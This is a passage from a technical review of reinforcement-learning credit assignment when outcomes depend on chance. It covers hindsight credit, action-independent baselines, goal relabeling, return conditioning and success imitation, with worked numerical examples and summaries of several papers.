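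In this example, the return form of hindsight credit has a variance of 0.035 when the rewards are 1 and 0, but 0.47 when they are 0 and −1. The outage baseline gives a variance of 0.41 in both cases, because any constant added to the rewards is also added to the baseline and cancels when the baseline is subtracted.

Now suppose that B often overloads the server, so that outages occur in 40% of its runs but only 4% of A's. B never fails otherwise, and A has a few ordinary failures. The success rates have not changed, so an agent that recorded only tools and results could not distinguish this situation from the previous one. The table shows 100 runs of each:

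| Cause of outages | Tool | Successes | Ordinary failures | Outages | Average credit, unweighted | Average credit, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of tool | A | 45 | 0 | 5 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Independent of tool | B | 30 | 15 | 5 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Mostly tool B | A | 45 | 3 | 2 | −0.02 | +0.15 |
| Mostly tool B | B | 30 | 0 | 20 | +0.02 | −0.15 |

Of the 78 runs without an outage, 75 now succeed, so their baseline is 0.96. B's outages score 0, as if they were bad luck, while each ordinary failure of A scores −0.96. The unweighted baseline therefore moves the policy toward the worse tool, and more data would make the agent more confident in that choice.

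Weighting corrects this. Tool A accounts for 48 of the 78 runs without an outage, so its weight is 0.5 / (48/78) = 0.81 and its baseline in those runs is 0.78. Tool B's weight is 1.3 and its baseline is 1.25. Averaged over all runs, including those with outages, the baseline is 0.75 for each tool.

### Where the information comes from

A designer can choose by hand which later information the baseline uses. Mesnard and colleagues list examples from earlier work, such as random inputs to a system, the simultaneous actions of other agents, and an opponent's private observations in the game StarCraft II. The designer needs access to this information, which the agent may lack, and has to know that the agent's action does not affect it.

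Another option is to learn a generative model of how the state, the action and a hidden noise variable produce the result of a run, where the noise is independent of the action. After the run, the agent infers a probability distribution over the noise. If the model is exactly right, one random draw from this distribution is independent of the action.

This is surprising because the inference itself uses the action. Suppose the agent cannot see the first kind of outage. If A fails, there must have been an outage, but if B fails, the probability of one is only 5/20, or 25%. A single draw therefore gives "outage" in 10% × 100% = 10% of A's runs and in 40% × 25% = 10% of B's. Many draws from the same failed run would reveal the tool, since all of them would be outages if A failed but only a quarter if B failed. Even so, the average of V(s, Φ) over the inferred distribution is a valid baseline.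 It is 0.83 after any success, 0 after A fails and 0.625 after B fails, so its mean is 0.75 for each tool.

Mesnard and colleagues mainly study a third option, which does not need a model of the environment. One network takes in the whole trajectory and produces a summary, Φ. A second network predicts the action from the state and the summary. The first network is trained to make the summary predict the return, with a penalty when the second network predicts the action better than the policy alone would. The penalty is zero only if the summary and the action are independent given the state.

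### When independence holds only roughly

Training rarely makes the penalty exactly zero. Any remaining link biases the comparison between two actions by the difference between their average baselines. If outages hit 10% of A's runs and 12% of B's, the measured gap between the tools shrinks by about 0.017. That hardly matters when the true gap is 0.3, but it could reverse the order of two tools that differ by 0.01. An ordinary baseline doesn't cause this bias, because even a poor estimate of V(s) is the same for every action.

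Mesnard and colleagues observed the problem in a task where an agent sees a number from −10 to 10 and should choose the same number. The reward is the negative squared error plus random noise. Afterwards the agent receives feedback that mixes the number, its choice and the noise. As the noise increased, ordinary policy gradient got much worse, while the method with a trained summary was mostly unaffected. But with very little noise, the trained-summary method did worse than at higher noise levels. Its summary still contained some information about the action, so the method attributed part of the action's effect on the reward to chance. Weakening the independence penalty made performance much worse.

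The two training goals conflict most in this low-noise case. The action explains nearly all the variation in the return, so a summary can predict the return well only by revealing the action.

### Luck as a position in the range of returns

*Quantile Credit Assignment* (Mesnard, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines luck by the return alone. A run's luck is its quantile level, the fraction of returns from the same state and action that are no higher than the run's own return. The baseline is the average, over the policy's actions, of the return each action would give at that level.

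Suppose a commuter picks equally between two routes, and good and bad days are equally common. The first route takes 30 minutes on a good day and 50 on a bad one, and the second takes 35 and 55. The overall average is 42.5 minutes, so a 50-minute trip on the first route looks 7.5 minutes worse than usual. Compared with the bad-day average of 52.5, it is 2.5 minutes better. On a good day, the first route also beats that day's average of 32.5 by 2.5 minutes, which matches its average advantage over the commuter's usual trip.

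The quantile level is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whichever action the agent takes, so it meets the independence condition without a penalty term. Mesnard, Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting update is unbiased and that the variance of the advantage estimate never increases. Both proofs assume exact quantiles, which a real agent has to learn.

They also tested a version that infers the luck level from the whole trajectory. In one task, the agent chose between two coloured squares, one of which earned 1 point, and received a random bonus of up to 5 points. A second room then showed the size of the bonus. The trajectory-based version and the trained-summary method both came close to the maximum of 9 correct choices. The version that used only the return did slightly better than ordinary policy gradient, which stayed at the chance level of 4.5.

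The quantile method assumes that a bad day for one route is also a bad day for the other. If rain slowed only the first route and sunshine only the second, the commuter who took 50 minutes in the rain should have taken the other route. The method would still give a credit of +2.5, which would be correct on average but wrong for that day.

Mesnard and colleagues use an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to show that this problem is general. A player guesses a hidden coin toss and learns only whether they won. In one version, the player wins by guessing correctly, while in the other, they win whenever the coin lands heads, whatever they guessed. The player wins half the time after either guess in both versions, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. But a different guess would always have changed the result in the first version and never in the second. We need to know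 which version was played to judge whether a particular win was skill or luck, but not to choose a policy, because the average effect of the guess is zero in both.

### Replaying a run with different actions

An agent with a simulator can try the alternatives. Li and colleagues do this in replays to separate skill from luck. They divide the change in return among the actions using Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory. An action's Shapley value is the average change in return from replacing it, taken over all the orders in which the actions could be replaced one by one.

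Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and requires two correct actions, and replacing either one with any other action causes failure. Testing the actions separately would give each a credit of 1, or 2 in total. Shapley values average over the orders in which the actions can be replaced. In each order, the first replacement loses the whole reward and the second loses nothing more. Each action comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a credit of 0.5.

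Li and colleagues prove that if the replacement actions come from the current policy, the average policy update is the same as with the original rewards. Other replacements divide the credit for the same run differently. In a small maze, an agent took 13 steps to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When the replacement actions were random, the credit was nearly equal across the steps. When they came from a policy that always took the shortest path to the next target but ignored walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit, because that policy would have taken them anyway.

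The method assumes that the noise is independent across steps and across state–action pairs. A replay therefore draws a new result wherever the state or the action differs from the original run. Li and colleagues point out that any environment can be described this way without changing its best policy. However, if tool A failed in an outage, a replay with tool B would randomly draw again whether there was an outage, unless the outage was part of the recorded state. The replay would then measure how B usually performs, not whether it would also have failed that day. The method also needs a simulator that can return to earlier states, so a log of the run is not enough.

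### Credit in a team of language models

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian et al., 2026) applies an action-independent baseline to two language models that solve mathematics problems together. The Thinker writes out reasoning, and the Solver uses it to answer. If both receive the same reward, the Thinker gets full credit even when the Solver would have answered correctly without that reasoning.

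Li, Tian and colleagues estimate the Thinker's contribution by having the Solver also answer the problem alone, then subtracting its solo reward from the team's. With rewards of 1 and 0, the Thinker gets +1 if only the team was right, −1 if only the solo answer was right, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong. They prove that subtracting the solo reward leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged, because the solo answer does not depend on what the Thinker wrote. The proof covers the raw difference, but in training they also rescale it, pass it through a curve that limits its size, and standardize it within each group of runs.

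The solo baseline is unbiased but a poor measure of luck. For a given problem, the solo answer is a separate random draw, so it reflects the problem's difficulty but not chance events in the team's attempt. If the team succeeds with probability q and the Solver alone with probability s, the average squared score is q + s(1 − 2q) with the solo baseline and q without it. Ignoring differences in the size of ∇ log π, the baseline reduces noise only if the team succeeds more than half the time. GRPO already adjusts for a problem's difficulty by subtracting the group mean, so subtracting the raw solo reward as well would only add noise.

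The results are mixed. With GRPO, counterfactual credit raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points compared with a shared reward for all four models tested. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the change ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the counterfactual method used extra computation for the solo answers, so the small gains on MATH500 are weak evidence that the credit itself was better.

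## Relabeling goals and imitating successes when outcomes depend on chance

Most of the corrections so far require the agent to estimate a probability, such as the chance that it took an action given the outcome. Two widely used kinds of method, goal relabeling and success imitation, do not. Goal relabeling treats a result that the agent reached by accident as if it had been the goal. Success imitation trains an agent to copy the actions from its successful runs. Both condition on results, and chance can make either teach the wrong behaviour, though under different conditions.

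### How goal relabeling works

Some agents, such as a robot arm that must push a block to whatever position a user names, have to pursue many goals. The policy takes the goal g as an extra input, π(a|s, g), and the agent gets a reward only when it reaches g. If it almost never reaches g by luck, it has almost nothing to learn from. *Hindsight policy gradients* (Rauber, Mutz and colleagues, 2017) tested agents that had to turn a row of 16 bits into a target pattern by flipping one bit at a time, and ordinary policy gradient methods never did better than chance.

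The failed runs still contain useful information. An agent that set out for Rome and ended up in Paris has found a way to get to Paris. Andrychowicz and colleagues built Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) on this idea in 2017. Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, describe its steps:

1. The agent receives a goal and pursues it until the run ends.
2. It stores the whole run in a memory.
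3. To train, it draws a single step from the memory, consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′.
4. With probability 1/(k + 1), it keeps the original goal. Otherwise it picks a random later state from the same run and uses that as the goal. The designer usually sets k to 4 or 8.
5. It works out the reward that the step earns under the chosen goal and updates its value estimates.

The update is a form of Q-learning, which moves the estimate of Q(s, a, g) toward

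reward + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′, g) over all next actions a′

Q here is the average return if the agent acts as well as possible after a, rather than following its current policy.

### Why relabeling is sound without chance

The Q-learning target is correct on average if each next state s′ appears in the training data as often as it follows action a in state s. It doesn't matter how often the states, actions and goals appear, so the agent can learn about Paris from a run to Rome. Relabeling biases the target because the agent picks the new goal after s′ has happened, so next states that led to Paris are too common among the steps labeled "Paris".

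This cannot happen in a deterministic environment, where a state and action allow only one next state. The choice of goal cannot make that next state more or less common. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that HER is unbiased in such environments if the agent can reach every target state from every starting state. Once the value estimates are correct, HER's updates average zero, so the estimates stay correct. The theorem covers many simulated robot tasks, including several on which HER performs well.

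### An action that jumps and freezes

To show the effect of chance, Blier and Ollivier add one action to any task with a finite number of states. The action moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there for the rest of the run. With n states, it reaches any given goal with probability 1/n, or 1% of the time if there are 100 states.

Suppose a jump lands in state 37 and the run stays there. Every later state is then 37, so relabeling makes 37 the goal and the jump counts as a success. A jump that lands in state 52 and stays there counts as a success at reaching 52, so no relabeled jump ever fails.

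The original goals that HER keeps do not correct this. Suppose that k is 4, all goals are equally common, and the agent jumps equally often whatever its goal. Then four fifths of the jumps with goal 37 come from relabeling, and all of them succeed. The other fifth succeed 1% of the time. HER therefore estimates the jump's chance of reaching state 37 at about 80%, and more data will not lower this estimate.

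Blier and Ollivier prove that if HER's estimates settle, they overstate the value of the jump for every goal and every state in which the agent is not yet frozen. In their experiments, HER learned to jump every time. They equate the error with a known psychological bias and cite Fischhoff's 1975 experiment on people who already knew an outcome. They do not develop the comparison, but HER's error is clearly similar, because after a jump lands in state 37, HER learns as if the jump had been likely to land there.

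Other kinds of chance do much less harm. The same experiments used a space where random noise shifted the agent slightly at every step. Without the freeze action, HER learned more efficiently there than the unbiased methods, even though the theorem does not cover noisy environments. This is probably because the noise affected all actions similarly, so it could inflate their values without changing their order. The jump differs from the other actions because its result depends entirely on chance, while theirs are fairly reliable.

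Blier and Ollivier also propose an unbiased method, δ-DQN, which splits each update into two parts. The first raises the value of the goal the agent has just reached. The second draws another goal independently of the run and updates its value without any reward. Because this second goal does not depend on s′, lucky next states get no extra weight. The method has higher variance, however. In FetchPush, where a simulated arm pushes a block, δ-DQN failed and HER succeeded.

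### Weighting the relabeled steps

Schramm and colleagues keep HER's relabeled goals and correct for the way it picks them. They describe the error as survivorship bias: if an accident can stop a robot from reaching g, relabeling picks g only in runs without the accident. Bayes' rule gives the size of the distortion:

P(s′|s, a, g) = P(s′|s, a) × f(g|s′) / f(g|s, a)

Here f is the probability that relabeling picks g, given either the state and action or the next state. It also depends on the goal the policy was pursuing and the number of steps left. The fraction corresponds to the hindsight ratio, but for next states instead of actions.

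Multiplying each relabeled step by the inverse of this fraction would undo the distortion if every next state could still lead to g. But a next state that rules g out never appears with the label g, so weights alone fail here, as they do in the V form when an action rules out a return. USHER, the method that Schramm and colleagues propose, therefore mixes in goals that it draws at random, independently of the run. If these make up a share α of the goals, the weight on each step is

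f(g|s, a) / [α × f(g|s, a) + (1 − α) × f(g|s′)]

One of their tests contains a shortcut with a 75% chance of disabling the robot. For simplicity, suppose a robot that gets through always reaches the goal, and relabeling then always picks that goal. Then f is 0.25 before the robot takes the shortcut, 1 after a safe passage and 0 after a breakdown. The relabeled steps contain only safe passages, so with α = 0.5, safe passages make up 62.5% of the mixed data. Each safe passage has a weight of 0.4 and each breakdown a weight of 2, so the weighted share of safe passages is 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.25, which is the true probability.

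USHER has to learn f from data, and it tracks two goals for each step. The first is the goal the policy was pursuing, which stays fixed because it affected everything the agent did next. USHER changes only the second, which determines the reward.

Large weights add noise, so Schramm and colleagues limit them to between 1/(1 + c) and 1 + c. They got the best performance with c at about 0.3. In the shortcut example, those limits would produce an estimate of about 50% instead of 25%. The bias from the limits was negligible in most environments once c was above 1, so the settings that worked best had more bias but less noise.

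The results match the theory well. HER took the risky shortcut, while USHER took the longer safe route. In a driving task, HER ran a red light and USHER waited for it to change. HER also always chose the freeze action, whereas USHER learned to reach its goals without freezing. When a simulated robot threw a ball and wind blew half the time, USHER succeeded in 75% of attempts and HER in 55%. The two methods performed about equally on deterministic robot-arm tasks.

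The evidence from a physical robot is weaker. USHER reached 6 of 10 goals and HER reached 4 of 10, a difference that could easily be luck. The gap in simulation was much larger (nearly 100% against about 50%). The proof assumes that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. The throwing task violated this assumption, because the wind stayed the same throughout each run but wasn't part of the state. USHER still did better than HER there, but it underestimated its rewards.

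### Summing over all goals

Rauber and colleagues also learn about one goal from runs that pursued another, and prove that their estimator is unbiased even when the environment is random. Blier and Ollivier write that this method has a bias similar to HER's, but give no proof or example.

The method applies importance sampling to goals. To learn about goal g from a run that pursued g′, it multiplies each reward by a product with one factor for every action up to that point:

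π(a|s, g) / π(a|s, g′)

Suppose the agent turns left at a junction 80% of the time when it is heading for Paris and 40% when it is heading for Rome. A left turn on the way to Rome then counts double when the agent learns about Paris, because it is twice as likely under that goal. The probabilities of the environment's responses cancel out of the comparison, because the environment responds to an action in the same way whatever the agent's goal.

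They cancel only if the choice of g does not depend on how the run turned out. The exact estimator meets this condition because it sums over every possible goal, weighting each by how often the environment assigns it. After a jump to state 37, goal 37 has a reward of 1 and the other 99 have 0. Over many jumps, the average reward for goal 37 is 0.01, which is correct.

A program can skip the goals with no reward, since adding zero changes nothing. The method then looks like relabeling, because only goals that the run reached appear in the calculation. But it still counts each failure as a run that contributes zero to the sum, whereas HER averages over the steps that carry a given goal, and most failures are missing from that average.

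Rauber and colleagues are therefore right about the exact estimator, which requires a known reward function and known goal probabilities. But this estimator made learning unstable, probably because of high variance, and their main experiments used variants that they call "compromised". One change rescales the weights across runs, which adds a bias that disappears with enough data. Others use only a sample of the goals that a run reached, or subtract a baseline only for those goals. In general, these make the estimator inconsistent, so an error can remain however much data the agent collects.

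Blier and Ollivier's remark may refer to these variants, though they do not say so. Sampling the goals could favour the freeze action, because a frozen run reaches very few goals and a limit of three per run would keep nearly all of them. A run that reached 30 goals would lose 27, and unless the method scaled up the remaining three, it would undervalue moving around.

The variants learned much faster than ordinary policy gradients on most tasks, including a maze in which a random move replaced the agent's choice 20% of the time. Removing the ratios made the results more sensitive to the training settings. None of the tasks had an action like the freeze action, so the experiments do not show whether the compromised versions would choose it.

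### Relabeling the runs of language models

*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies relabeling to language-model agents under the name Hindsight Supervised Learning. A large model reads each finished run of a much smaller agent and, using a description of the possible goals, lists every goal the agent achieved. In one run, the agent's task was to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet, but it put a mug in the fridge instead, so the run became a demonstration of how to put a mug in a fridge.

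The large model also marks which actions were relevant to the new goal. The agent then trains to imitate these actions, alongside a set of correct demonstrations. Runs with many relevant actions and few wasted ones get more weight.

On ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, relabeling raised the success rate in unfamiliar rooms from 75.9% to 96.3%, averaged over three training runs. On WebShop, where each attempt can achieve only one goal, the score rose from 62.6 to 66.5 out of 100. Li, Wu and colleagues checked 200 relabeled demonstrations by hand and found that 180 were correct. In one of the incorrect ones, the agent had cooled a tomato but never put it in the fridge.

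The method does not correct for chance or detect lucky successes. If a risky action happens to work, the large model will rightly mark it as relevant, but if the same action fails, the run either becomes a demonstration of some other goal or drops out of the data. Li, Wu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the agent can be from an ideal policy, and one term in it is the gap between the relabeled demonstrations and ideal behaviour. Lucky demonstrations would widen that gap.

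Hidden information can have the same effect as chance. An agent that doesn't know which drawer holds a key may open the right one first. The resulting demonstration has no wasted steps, so the weighting favours it, but the choice of drawer is not worth copying. The gains on ALFWorld suggest that such cases did little harm there, but they are weaker evidence about tasks in which a tempting action often fails.

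Blier and Ollivier's theorem would not cover this method even in a deterministic environment, because the agent copies actions instead of learning values. A run can reach its goal by a detour, and an agent that copies the run will copy the detour too. This is why the relevance labels matter. With 800 correct demonstrations, ignoring the labels lowered the success rate in unfamiliar rooms from 83.6% to 58.2%.

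### Asking for a high return

Return-conditioned policies also copy actions, but they sort runs by return instead of by goal. The model learns to predict the agent's action from the state and the return that the run went on to earn. When it is later given a high return, it produces the kind of action that came before such returns in the data. The best-known example is Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021).

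*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that training a model to imitate runs that reached a target return can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose an agent has chosen equally often between a sure gain of 1 and a bet that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise loses 2. On average the bet returns 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. Every run that earned 10 was a bet, so a model trained on these runs and given a target of 10 will always bet, losing 0.8 on average.

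Setting a modest target does not always help. In an example from Paster and colleagues, one option always earns 1, while a gamble that averages −2.5 sometimes earns exactly 1 too. One third of the runs that earned 1 came from the gamble, so a model with a target of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17.

Paster and colleagues prove that a model of this kind reliably reaches its target if and only if the target carries no information about the environment's chance events. More precisely, knowing the target must not change the probability of the next state, given everything that happened before it. A return of 10 fails this test because it reveals that the bet won. A deterministic environment has no chance events, so a model with enough data can repeat any return in its training set.

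The condition in an earlier draft used only the latest state and action. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, found a counterexample, and the corrected theorem requires a policy that takes the whole run so far as input.

### Removing luck from the target

As a remedy, Paster and colleagues propose ESPER, which replaces the return with an average that does not depend on luck. A network first sorts the runs into clusters. Its training favours clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes clusters that help a second network predict what the environment does next. ESPER then estimates the average return in each cluster and trains a policy to predict actions from the state and this average.

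For the bet, one cluster would ideally hold all the bets, won or lost, with an average of −0.8, and the other would hold the sure gains, with an average of 1. The highest available target is then 1, which leads to the sure gain. This clustering does the reverse of the trained summary that Mesnard and colleagues use as a baseline, which keeps information about luck and removes information about the action.

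In Paster and colleagues' gambling task, ESPER earned the maximum of 1.0, while the return-conditioned model earned about zero. In a version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, ESPER won 81% of games, the return-conditioned model won 57%, and conservative Q-learning, a strong method based on learned values, won 70%. Training the return-conditioned model on all five million frames instead of 5% of them did not improve it, as one would expect if its problem was bias and not variance.

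The Connect Four task used to test ESPER shows how luck gets into the data. Half of the recorded games came from a player who put every piece in the rightmost column, which wins only if the opponent fails to block. The opponent failed to block 20% of the time. If a model is trained only on the wins, this strategy succeeds every time it appears in the training data. ESPER learned to win almost every game with a different strategy.

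ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can vary with the clustering. Yang and colleagues also condition only on what the agent controls. They report better results than return conditioning in highly random environments, but their method still has difficulty combining the good parts of different runs into a better run.

### When copying successes is an improvement

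Despite these failures, an agent can sometimes safely copy successful runs when chance is involved. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that if every run either succeeds or fails, and the aim is to succeed as often as possible, exactly copying the successful actions never does worse than the original policy.

The new policy is the hindsight distribution for success:

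new π(a|s) = π(a|s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

where Q and V are probabilities of success and Q/V is the hindsight ratio for success. In the two-tool example, this is the policy that chose A 60% of the time and succeeded in 78% of runs, up from 75%. Some of the copied runs are lucky successes with B. But an action's share grows only if it succeeds more often than average, so these runs cannot make B gain on A.

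For a single decision, the proof is short. The new success rate is

Σ new π(a|s) × Q(s, a) = Σ π(a|s) × Q(s, a)² / V(s) = V(s) + Var(Q) / V(s)

where Var(Q) is the variance of Q across the old policy's actions. A variance is never negative, so the success rate cannot fall. In longer tasks, the same inequality holds in every state, and standard results on policy improvement extend it to the whole run. No step of this proof requires a deterministic environment.

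Russo also shows that the method makes conservative updates. In each state, the relative gain in success rate from the new choice of action equals the average squared relative change in the action probabilities, a measure of how much the policy changed. For the two tools, each probability changes by 20%, so the average square is 0.04 and the success rate rises by 4%, from 0.75 to 0.78. If two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of copying closes only 1% of the gap between choosing at random and always choosing the better one.

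Repeating the process with new runs multiplies the odds of choosing A over B by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 each round, so after ten rounds the agent chooses A about 98% of the time. But it can never discover an action that it doesn't already try.

Russo proves that the method's first gradient step toward the successful actions equals the average REINFORCE update divided by the success rate. In the two-tool example, that is 0.3/0.75 = 0.4. If the agent collects new runs after every step, the two methods differ only in step size. If it keeps training on the old successes, its probability of choosing A approaches 60%, which is A's share of those successes.

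Deterministic dynamics matter for a different reason here. When outcomes depend on chance, successful runs contain more good luck than the agent will meet later, because the agent can copy the actions in those runs but not the luck. Suppose a server outage hits 10% of runs, and the agent succeeds in only 5% of runs with an outage and 83% of runs without one. Outages then appear in only about 0.7% of the successful runs. An agent trained on those runs will face outages about 15 times as often as they appeared in its training data, and it may have learned little about handling them.

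Russo's bound on the loss from imperfect copying grows with the square root of this mismatch. The mismatch is zero in a deterministic environment, such as ordinary text generation, where each step just adds a token to the text so far. It can be above zero for an agent that calls outside tools whose results depend on chance.

### The premise that separates the two results

Copying works when the agent should maximize the probability of the copied event. It helps in the two-tool example because that event is success, and the aim is to make success as likely as possible. It fails in the bet because the copied event is a return of 10, while the aim is a high average return. Betting every time makes a return of 10 as likely as possible without achieving that aim. Chance is present in both examples, so it cannot explain why copying helps in one and fails in the other.

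Changing the definition of success in the bet example shows this directly. Russo describes a definition that preserves the original aim. First rescale the returns to run from 0 to 1, so that −2 becomes 0, 1 becomes 0.25 and 10 becomes 1. Then mark each run as a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. The chance of success now rises and falls with the average return, and the guarantee applies. The table shows one round of copying under three definitions, starting from equal use of both options:

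| Definition of success | Success rate of the bet | Success rate of the sure gain | New share of the sure gain | New average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | | | 50% | 0.10 |
| Return of 10 | 10% | 0% | 0% | −0.80 |
| Random mark based on the return | 10% | 25% | 71% | 0.49 |
| Any positive return | 10% | 100% | 91% | 0.84 |

The last definition does not always preserve the aim, but it gives the best result here because it separates the two options more sharply. Russo proves that the gain from such a substitute depends on how much its success rate varies between actions and how closely that variation follows the true objective. In an example with 100 options, 99 had volatile rewards averaging 0.5, and one reliably gave about 0.9. Raising the return required for success helped at first, because the reliable option passed the threshold more often than the others. Beyond a certain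 point, only the volatile options passed regularly, and copying successes made the agent worse.

The two theorems also guarantee different things. Paster and colleagues ask when an agent will reach its target every time, while Russo asks only whether it will do better than before. An agent that copies the successful uses of the two tools does better than before but still fails in 22% of runs, so it meets only Russo's standard.

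Russo's guarantee compares the new policy with the one that produced the runs, and relabeled successes come from runs that pursued other goals. Suppose the agent already uses A in 90% of the runs that pursue a certain goal, but in only 10% of the runs that pursue other goals. If the two tools reach the goal at their usual rates, A again accounts for only about 14% of the accidental successes in those other runs. Imitating these successes improves on the 10%, but it pulls the agent away from the 90% it had already learned for this goal.

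## Simulations in which the true credit is known

The proofs for hindsight credit assume an exact hindsight distribution, h, and do not bound the variance of individual estimates. Researchers can test both points in a simulated task with few states, where they can calculate the true advantages and the exact h, then run a method once with that h and once with an h that the agent has to learn. If an unbiased method fails even with the exact h, its estimates are too noisy, but if it fails only with the learned h, the cause is error in h.

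### Three test tasks from 2019

Harutyunyan and colleagues designed three small tasks and averaged 100 runs on each. They compared an agent that learned h alongside its policy to an ordinary policy gradient method with a learned V.

In the shortcut task, the agent moves along a chain of states towards a goal. In each state it can take one step along the chain or jump straight to the goal. It loses 1 point for every step and gains 1 for reaching the goal. If the policy rarely jumps, the ordinary method has little data on jumping. Hindsight credit conditioned on states also uses runs that took the long path to learn about the jump, because both lead to the same goal, and agents trained with it switched to the shortcut sooner. Harutyunyan and colleagues also estimated the jump's advantage from 1,000 runs of a fixed policy and compared the estimates with the calculated value. The advantage was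 harder to estimate when jumps were rarer, but the hindsight estimates stayed closer to the true value.

In the delayed effect task, the first choice determines whether the last step gives a reward or a penalty of 1 point. The states in between look the same after either choice and give random rewards. State conditioning performed best as this noise grew, but return conditioning did no better than the ordinary method. The return adds the noise to the one reward that depends on the first choice, so the agent has to learn the distribution of the noise before it can infer anything about that choice from a return. Learning that distribution is as hard as learning the values directly.

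In the ambiguous bandit, the agent chooses once between two actions, each of which usually leads to its own state but sometimes to the other action's state. Rewards in the two states average 1 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, so a single reward is weak evidence about the action. State conditioning and return conditioning both beat the ordinary method when the agent could see which state it had reached. When it could not, return conditioning still helped, but state conditioning failed because the visible state carried no information about the action.

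One success in the delayed effect task came from an error in h. In this version, the agent looked only three steps ahead in a five-step chain and used its estimate of V for the rest. The state three steps ahead looked the same after either choice, so the exact ratio was 1 and hindsight should not have helped. State conditioning learned the task anyway. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that h was changing faster than the policy. If the agent had recently favoured the bad action, V was negative in the middle of the chain and h for the bad action was above π. Multiplying the positive gap between h and π by the negative value gave an update that discouraged the bad action. The effect persisted when they changed the learning rates and starting values.

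### When the future state reveals the action

State conditioning becomes REINFORCE if the future state records the agent's action. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this is common, because a policy needs detailed states to act well. With detailed states, such as camera images or continuous positions, almost every action leads to a slightly different state.

The problem appears in a task where an agent moves along a track. The agent can pick up a key in the first step, then passes apples with varying random rewards, and reaches a door that opens onto a treasure if it has the key. The state records whether the agent has the key, so state conditioning gives the decision about the key credit for every apple, although the key has no effect on apples. The noise from the apple rewards obscures the treasure's contribution.

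Their method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), conditions on the reward instead. An apple of a given value is equally likely with or without the key, so it adds nothing to the key's credit. The treasure appears only if the agent has the key, so it still counts toward that credit.

Meulemans and colleagues put 100 steps between the key and the door, gave each method its exact ratios or values, and averaged the results over 30 training runs. COCOA solved the task almost immediately, as fast as a method that used the true Q. State conditioning barely beat REINFORCE and did not learn to pick up the key consistently, even though its estimates were unbiased. Return conditioning did about as badly, but its estimates are biased in this task even with the exact h.

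COCOA also learned faster than the other methods when the agents had to learn their ratios or values. Learning Q took more data because Q sums the rewards from the apples and the treasure, whereas each ratio concerns a single reward. As the distance between key and door increased, the other methods got worse, while COCOA stayed fairly steady.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that conditioning on less information gives lower variance, as long as the information is still enough to predict the reward. Their proof covers a simple setting where the agent learns only its first action and rewards come only at the last step. With the two tools and exact ratios for all actions, the slope estimates have a variance of 0.03 if the agent conditions only on success or failure. The variance is 1.47 if it conditions on a log that also names the tool in a random half of the runs, and 2.91 if the log names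 the tool in every run, the same as for REINFORCE without a baseline. In all three cases the estimates average 0.3, the true slope.

Conditioning on rewards can work less well when different objects give the same reward. When Meulemans and colleagues gave the treasure the same value as one kind of apple, the reward no longer identified the treasure and COCOA's performance fell. A version that conditioned on learned features of the rewarding object was not affected. The opposite problem arises if every state has a slightly different reward, because the reward then identifies the state, and possibly the action too.

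Li and colleagues check COCOA against five desirable properties and find that it fully meets only one: actions without a causal effect get no credit. For example, the credits it assigns in a run need not add up to the run's total return. A policy gradient can be correct even when they don't, so this failure matters more for explaining a single run than for training.

### Noise in the immediate reward

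COCOA uses the hindsight ratio only for later rewards. It uses the REINFORCE update for the reward in the same step as the action, so that the agent does not have to learn a model of immediate rewards. Ramesh and colleagues show that this use of REINFORCE can make COCOA very noisy even when h is exact.

The simulations use a version of the umbrella problem, named after the morning decision to take an umbrella, which matters only if it rains in the afternoon. The agent sees one of two contexts and makes 50 choices between two actions, but only the first choice matters. The last step gives a reward of +0.02 if the first choice matched the context and −0.02 if it did not. Every earlier step gives a reward of −0.08 or +0.12 at random. The random reward in the first step alone is therefore four or six times as large in magnitude as the reward that depends on the agent's choice.

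With the exact h, COCOA learned much more slowly than Reward Hindsight Credit Assignment (R-HCA), the method Ramesh and colleagues propose. In COCOA, each random reward makes the action taken at that step more or less likely, and since one network chooses all the actions, these 49 random updates interfere with learning the first choice. R-HCA applies the hindsight ratio to immediate rewards too. A random reward carries no information about the action, so its ratio is 1 for both actions and the update is zero.

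For a single decision, COCOA is the same as REINFORCE without a baseline, and Ramesh and colleagues prove that

variance of COCOA = variance of R-HCA + average variance of COCOA's estimate given the state and the reward

The last term is the noise from sampling the agent's action, which R-HCA removes by averaging over the actions. For the two tools, this term accounts for 2.88 of COCOA's variance of 2.91.

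Ramesh and colleagues checked the theorem on a choice between two actions whose rewards average −0.5 and 0.5 with a standard deviation of 5. They drew 1,000 samples for each of two policies. The gradient here is with respect to a score that determines the probability of the better action:

| Probability of the better action | True gradient | COCOA: mean | COCOA: variance | R-HCA: mean | R-HCA: variance |
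|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 5.99 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.07 | 2.17 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

At 50%, COCOA needs about 96 runs, and R-HCA about two, before the standard error of the average is as small as the gradient. But as with the two tools, the exact h already contains the answer, and every R-HCA estimate at 50% points in the right direction.

### Tasks that favour other methods

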